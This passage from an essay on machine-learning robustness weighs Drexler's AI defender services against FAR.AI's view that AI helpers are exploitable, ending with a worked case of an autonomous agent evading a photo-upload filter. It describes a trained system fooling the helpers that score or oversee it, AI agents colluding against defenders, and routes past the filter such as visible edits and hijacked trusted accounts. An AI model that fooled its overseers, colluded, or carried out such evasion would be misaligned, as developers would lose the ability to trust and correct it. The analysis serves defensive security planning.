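But a realistic set $S$ may not contain the whole ball, and robustness on $S$ requires robustness only on the part of the ball that lies inside $S$. The attack on MNIST that redraws the background leaves the digit unchanged, while most pictures in the L∞ ball change the digit's pixels too. A network could withstand every background and still fail in the ball. Some balls also contain pictures that no longer fit their original label, and a good classifier should change its answer there.

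A secure system may not need even that much, because its other parts can make up for the model's errors. A self-driving car has to cope with missing stop signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues also mention that Apple's face unlock uses a depth map and a heat map of the face as well as a picture, so fooling the picture classifier alone isn't enough. They conclude that without certainty about the attacker's constraints, more robustness has "no clear relationship to security", which is much less favourable to the ball than the phrase Rando and colleagues attribute to them.

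Whether an error matters can also depend on what the attacker wants. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, describes a hypothetical self-driving car trained with a flawed scoring system. The car earns 1 point for arriving, 3 points for circling the block when it sees stickers in a certain pattern, and −10 points for crashing. An attacker with the right stickers can delay the passenger by keeping the car circling. Crashing still scores lowest, so the flaw doesn't help an attacker who wants to kill the passenger.

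### Narrow AI services as defenders

Most of the defenders in these experiments were single models with one job. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a much more capable defender. He expects advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, which together could do nearly everything people do, often better. A service with a bounded task can still be highly skilled. A translation service, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of psychology and engineering, but it only translates text.

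Drexler wrote his table of contents to serve as an overview. In its headings, he claims that highly capable services will or could come before highly capable agents, that "unopposed preparation enables strong defensive capabilities", and that strong defences can constrain agents that cause trouble.

This collection of services would have two advantages over the defenders that lost in earlier tests. First, it would keep changing, because some services would monitor the others, upgrade them and develop new ones. An attacker who practised against a frozen copy, as the Go adversaries did, might find that the real system had changed. Second, it would have time to prepare before a dangerous agent existed.

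The argument depends heavily on the word "unopposed". The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were not the superintelligent ones Drexler had in mind, but the incident suggests that attackers may not wait for defenders to finish preparing. Drexler also concedes in his headings that AI services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and that his brief analysis of defence leaves many questions open.

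Drexler recommends testing each service on its task before anyone uses it. This is good practice but limited help here, because ordinary tests measure how a service handles the inputs its developers expect, and an attacker looks for inputs they didn't expect.

### When the defenders are exploitable

FAR.AI, whose researchers worked on the Go attacks, is much less hopeful about AI defenders. When it published *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, it knew of no machine-learning system with a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. It worries most about developers who use AI helpers to train or check a more powerful "main" system. If the main system can fool the helpers, the developers may end up with a system that only appears to do what they intended.

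The risk depends on how easily the main system can exploit a helper and how much it gains by doing so. These are FAR.AI's own subjective ratings:

| What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the main system's behaviour during training | Medium | High | High |
| Helps people judge work that is too hard for them to judge alone | Medium | High | High |
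| Supplies examples for the main system to copy | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Consults copies of itself, to build a stronger model | High | Low | Medium |
| Inspects or tests the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

A helper that gives scores is in the worst position, because training rewards the main system for any mistake that raises its score. A main system trained only to copy examples gains little from fooling a defender. A final inspection is hard to fool, since the main system may have little information about the test and get only one attempt. But if the system fails, a developer who has spent a fortune on it will probably adjust the training and inspect it again rather than discard it, giving the system another attempt.

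FAR.AI's second concern, which is closer to the problem here, is that an AI system with good intentions may be unable to restrain hostile people or agents that can exploit it. This would be a serious weakness in Drexler's security services, even if they worked well without an attacker.

The essay counts robustness as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if a trickster could permanently gain an extra 10% in trades with them. It gives a 20% chance that robustness is solved before transformative AI (AI that changes society profoundly), 45% that it is solved afterwards, and 35% that it never is. These are personal estimates from March 2023, made without a formula.

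One reason to hope for a solution after transformative AI is that companies and governments will have a much stronger incentive to pay for better defences once much of the economy runs on AI systems that attackers can exploit. AI could also do some of the research. Attackers would benefit from automated research too, so it only helps defenders if there are defences that are hard to find but very hard to break once found. The essay's example is cryptography, where codebreakers kept defeating new ciphers for decades. One of these, the Data Encryption Standard of 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study.

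The comparison with ciphers is encouraging but loose. Cipher designers can define failure precisely and assume that the attacker may send anything. Nobody has a comparable definition of a harmful answer from a language model, so it is unclear what a finished defence would have to guarantee.

The pessimistic case is that better machine learning will keep helping attackers and defenders about equally. General intelligence may not be enough to prevent manipulation, since people have lost their savings, freedom and sometimes lives to cults. *Exploitable by Default*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with FAR.AI founder Adam Gleave, has a similar outlook. Making attacks very hard in Go would be "not much consolation" to anyone securing general-purpose AI, which people keep connecting to more things.

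*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* concedes that most of the evidence comes from settings unlike the ones it warns about. It calls for measurements of how robustness grows with a model's size and training, to see whether robustness is keeping up with capability. Bartoldson and colleagues have since fitted curves of this kind for CIFAR10, but only for perturbations inside the L∞ ball. A curve for attackers who can use any method would help much more in deciding whether Drexler or FAR.AI is right, but it would be much harder to measure.

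### Layered defences and vulnerable attackers

A defender doesn't have to rely on one model. If $M_i$ is the set of attacks that layer $i$ misses, a system with $k$ layers is secure when no useful attack gets past them all:

$$A\cap W\cap M_1\cap\dots\cap M_k=\varnothing .$$

As with combined filters, another layer helps only if it catches attacks that the others miss. FAR.AI therefore recommends helpers of different kinds, such as one that tries to make the main system misbehave and one that examines its internal workings. Only one helper needs to recognize an attack and raise an alarm. But attacks often transfer between models, and a capable attacker could combine tricks aimed at several helpers. The alarm also has to lead to action, which didn't happen at OpenAI in June 2026.

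Layers made of AI systems have a further weakness if the systems can cooperate against the defender. Drexler's headings describe collusion as fragile and easy to disrupt, at least among AI systems that answer questions under suitable conditions. OpenAI's agents did cooperate once their isolation failed, so a defender has to check that those conditions hold.

Defenders can also change the order of moves. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier saved version and training it again with the latest helper. The helper can then use what it learned from an earlier attack, so it only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick. If the two training runs produce very different systems, the first system may have exploited the earlier helper. This works during training because developers can restore an earlier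 version of the model, but it can't reverse real losses, such as a theft from a bank.

Another reply is that attacking agents are exploitable too. An agent that breaks into a company has to read the company's files and web pages, so the defender could plant instructions there to mislead it, much as criminals plant them in invoices. This would be a useful extra layer of defence, but it helps the defender less than it seems to. The defender may never have seen the agent it needs to mislead, whereas the attacker can often study the defender in advance. And if the planted instructions mislead one copy of the agent, the attacker can start another and tell it to ignore them.

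FAR.AI considers what would happen if no AI system ever became robust. The systems might exploit one another constantly, hold back for fear of retaliation, or agree not to attack. One system might also become strong enough to defend itself against all the rest, which would bring its own dangers. Retaliation is a poor deterrent against hackers because many people are able to attack and it is often hard to tell who did. Agreements would require a way to check that an AI system had given up the ability to attack. In either case, the attacker's own weaknesses help only if the defender can identify and reach the attacker.

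### An upload filter and an autonomous agent

Suppose a photo-sharing website wants to buy a filter for forbidden pictures. The vendor claims 70% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The website expects attacks from an autonomous agent that can write code, edit and generate pictures, and open new accounts. The agent's operator wants any one forbidden picture to stay public for 24 hours and has given the agent a $500 budget. The agent has no copy of the filter. The details and prices are invented.

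The claim covers little of the agent's action space. The agent can start from any forbidden picture, and its only constraint is that people must still recognise the content. It can crop, rotate, recolour or partly cover the picture, or generate a new one. Most of the resulting pictures lie outside every ball the vendor tested.

Next, the website should check the claim within its own bound. A score of 70% is a little below the best results on CIFAR10, but those images are tiny. On ImageNet, the best networks score about 62% at half the bound. Choosing between "forbidden" and "allowed" is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so the claim could be true, but it needs an independent test with AutoAttack and an adaptive attack.

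The website should also ask which pictures the 70% refers to. The agent gains only when the filter lets a forbidden picture through, while robust accuracy may also count allowed pictures that an attack gets blocked. If half the test pictures were forbidden, the filter's score on those could be anywhere from 40% to 100%:

$$0.5\times 0.4+0.5\times 1=0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.4=0.7 .$$

If only a tenth of the pictures were forbidden, the filter could have scored 70% under attack by getting about 78% of the allowed pictures right and missing every forbidden one. Suppose the vendor can show that the 70% applies to forbidden pictures alone.

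Evidence from other systems suggests that visible changes would lower the score considerably. Shifts and rotations cut the accuracy of Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained network to about 9%, though that attacker had access to the network. The advertisers that Yuan and colleagues studied got past commercial detectors with visible edits. Neither result is a measurement of this filter, but both make a score well below 70% plausible.

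Instant answers to uploads would help the agent improve its pictures, while delayed answers and account closures would slow it down.

The website can estimate the effect of its own rules. Suppose it closes an account after one forbidden upload, whether the filter blocks it or staff remove it later, and a replacement costs 30 dollars. Each account then gives the agent one attempt. The 30% of pictures that the filter misses within the bound can serve as a first guess at its miss rate:

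| Filter's accuracy under attack | Forbidden pictures that staff remove within 24 hours | Accounts per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | none | 3.3 | $100 |
| 80% | none | 5 | $150 |
| 70% | 90% of those that get through | 33 | $1,000 |
| 80% | 90% of those that get through | 50 | $1,500 |

A ten-point improvement in the filter raises the agent's costs by half, while quick removal by staff multiplies them by ten. Gilmer and colleagues similarly argue that on websites where users can report pictures, a weak classifier may be good enough if people correct its mistakes. People make mistakes too, and in this example the staff would have to catch nine in ten of the pictures the filter misses to have that effect.

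The agent can afford 16 accounts. Without staff removal, it is almost certain to succeed. With removal, its chance is $1-0.97^{16}$, or about 39%. The 39% assumes the filter's miss rate for faint changes. If visible edits got 80% of forbidden pictures past the filter, each account would have an 8% chance of success and the overall chance would rise to 74%.

The agent may not need to fool the filter. It could take over a trusted account whose uploads skip the check, hide the picture in the middle of a video, or post it as a profile photo if the filter doesn't cover those. The website should block these routes before paying for a more robust model.

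The 70% figure gives the website no good reason to expect the filter to stop this agent, though the filter may still be worth buying to catch careless uploads and as one layer among several. We can be very confident of this conclusion because it depends only on the agent being able to submit pictures outside the ball. Whether the agent would succeed is less certain. If accounts are cheap, answers are instant and staff remove nothing, a 90% chance of success seems reasonable. If accounts are expensive, answers are delayed and removal is prompt, the chance could be from about 30% to 75%. That range is wide mostly because nobody has measured how the filter handles visible edits.

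A realistic trial could change the verdict and the prediction. The website would tell an independent team of people and AI agents how all its defences work and let them choose their own pictures, edits and routes. For material that is illegal to possess, the team would use a harmless stand-in that the filter also blocks. Each campaign would have the same 500-dollar budget and face the website's real account rules. It would succeed if a forbidden picture stayed public for 24 hours.

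If 30 such campaigns all failed, the website's operators could be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten would succeed (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), provided that the campaigns were independent. Thirty attempts by one team using the same trick would be much weaker evidence. Thirty independent failed campaigns would justify relying on the whole system against agents about as capable as those in the trial, until the operators change the defences or a more capable agent appears.
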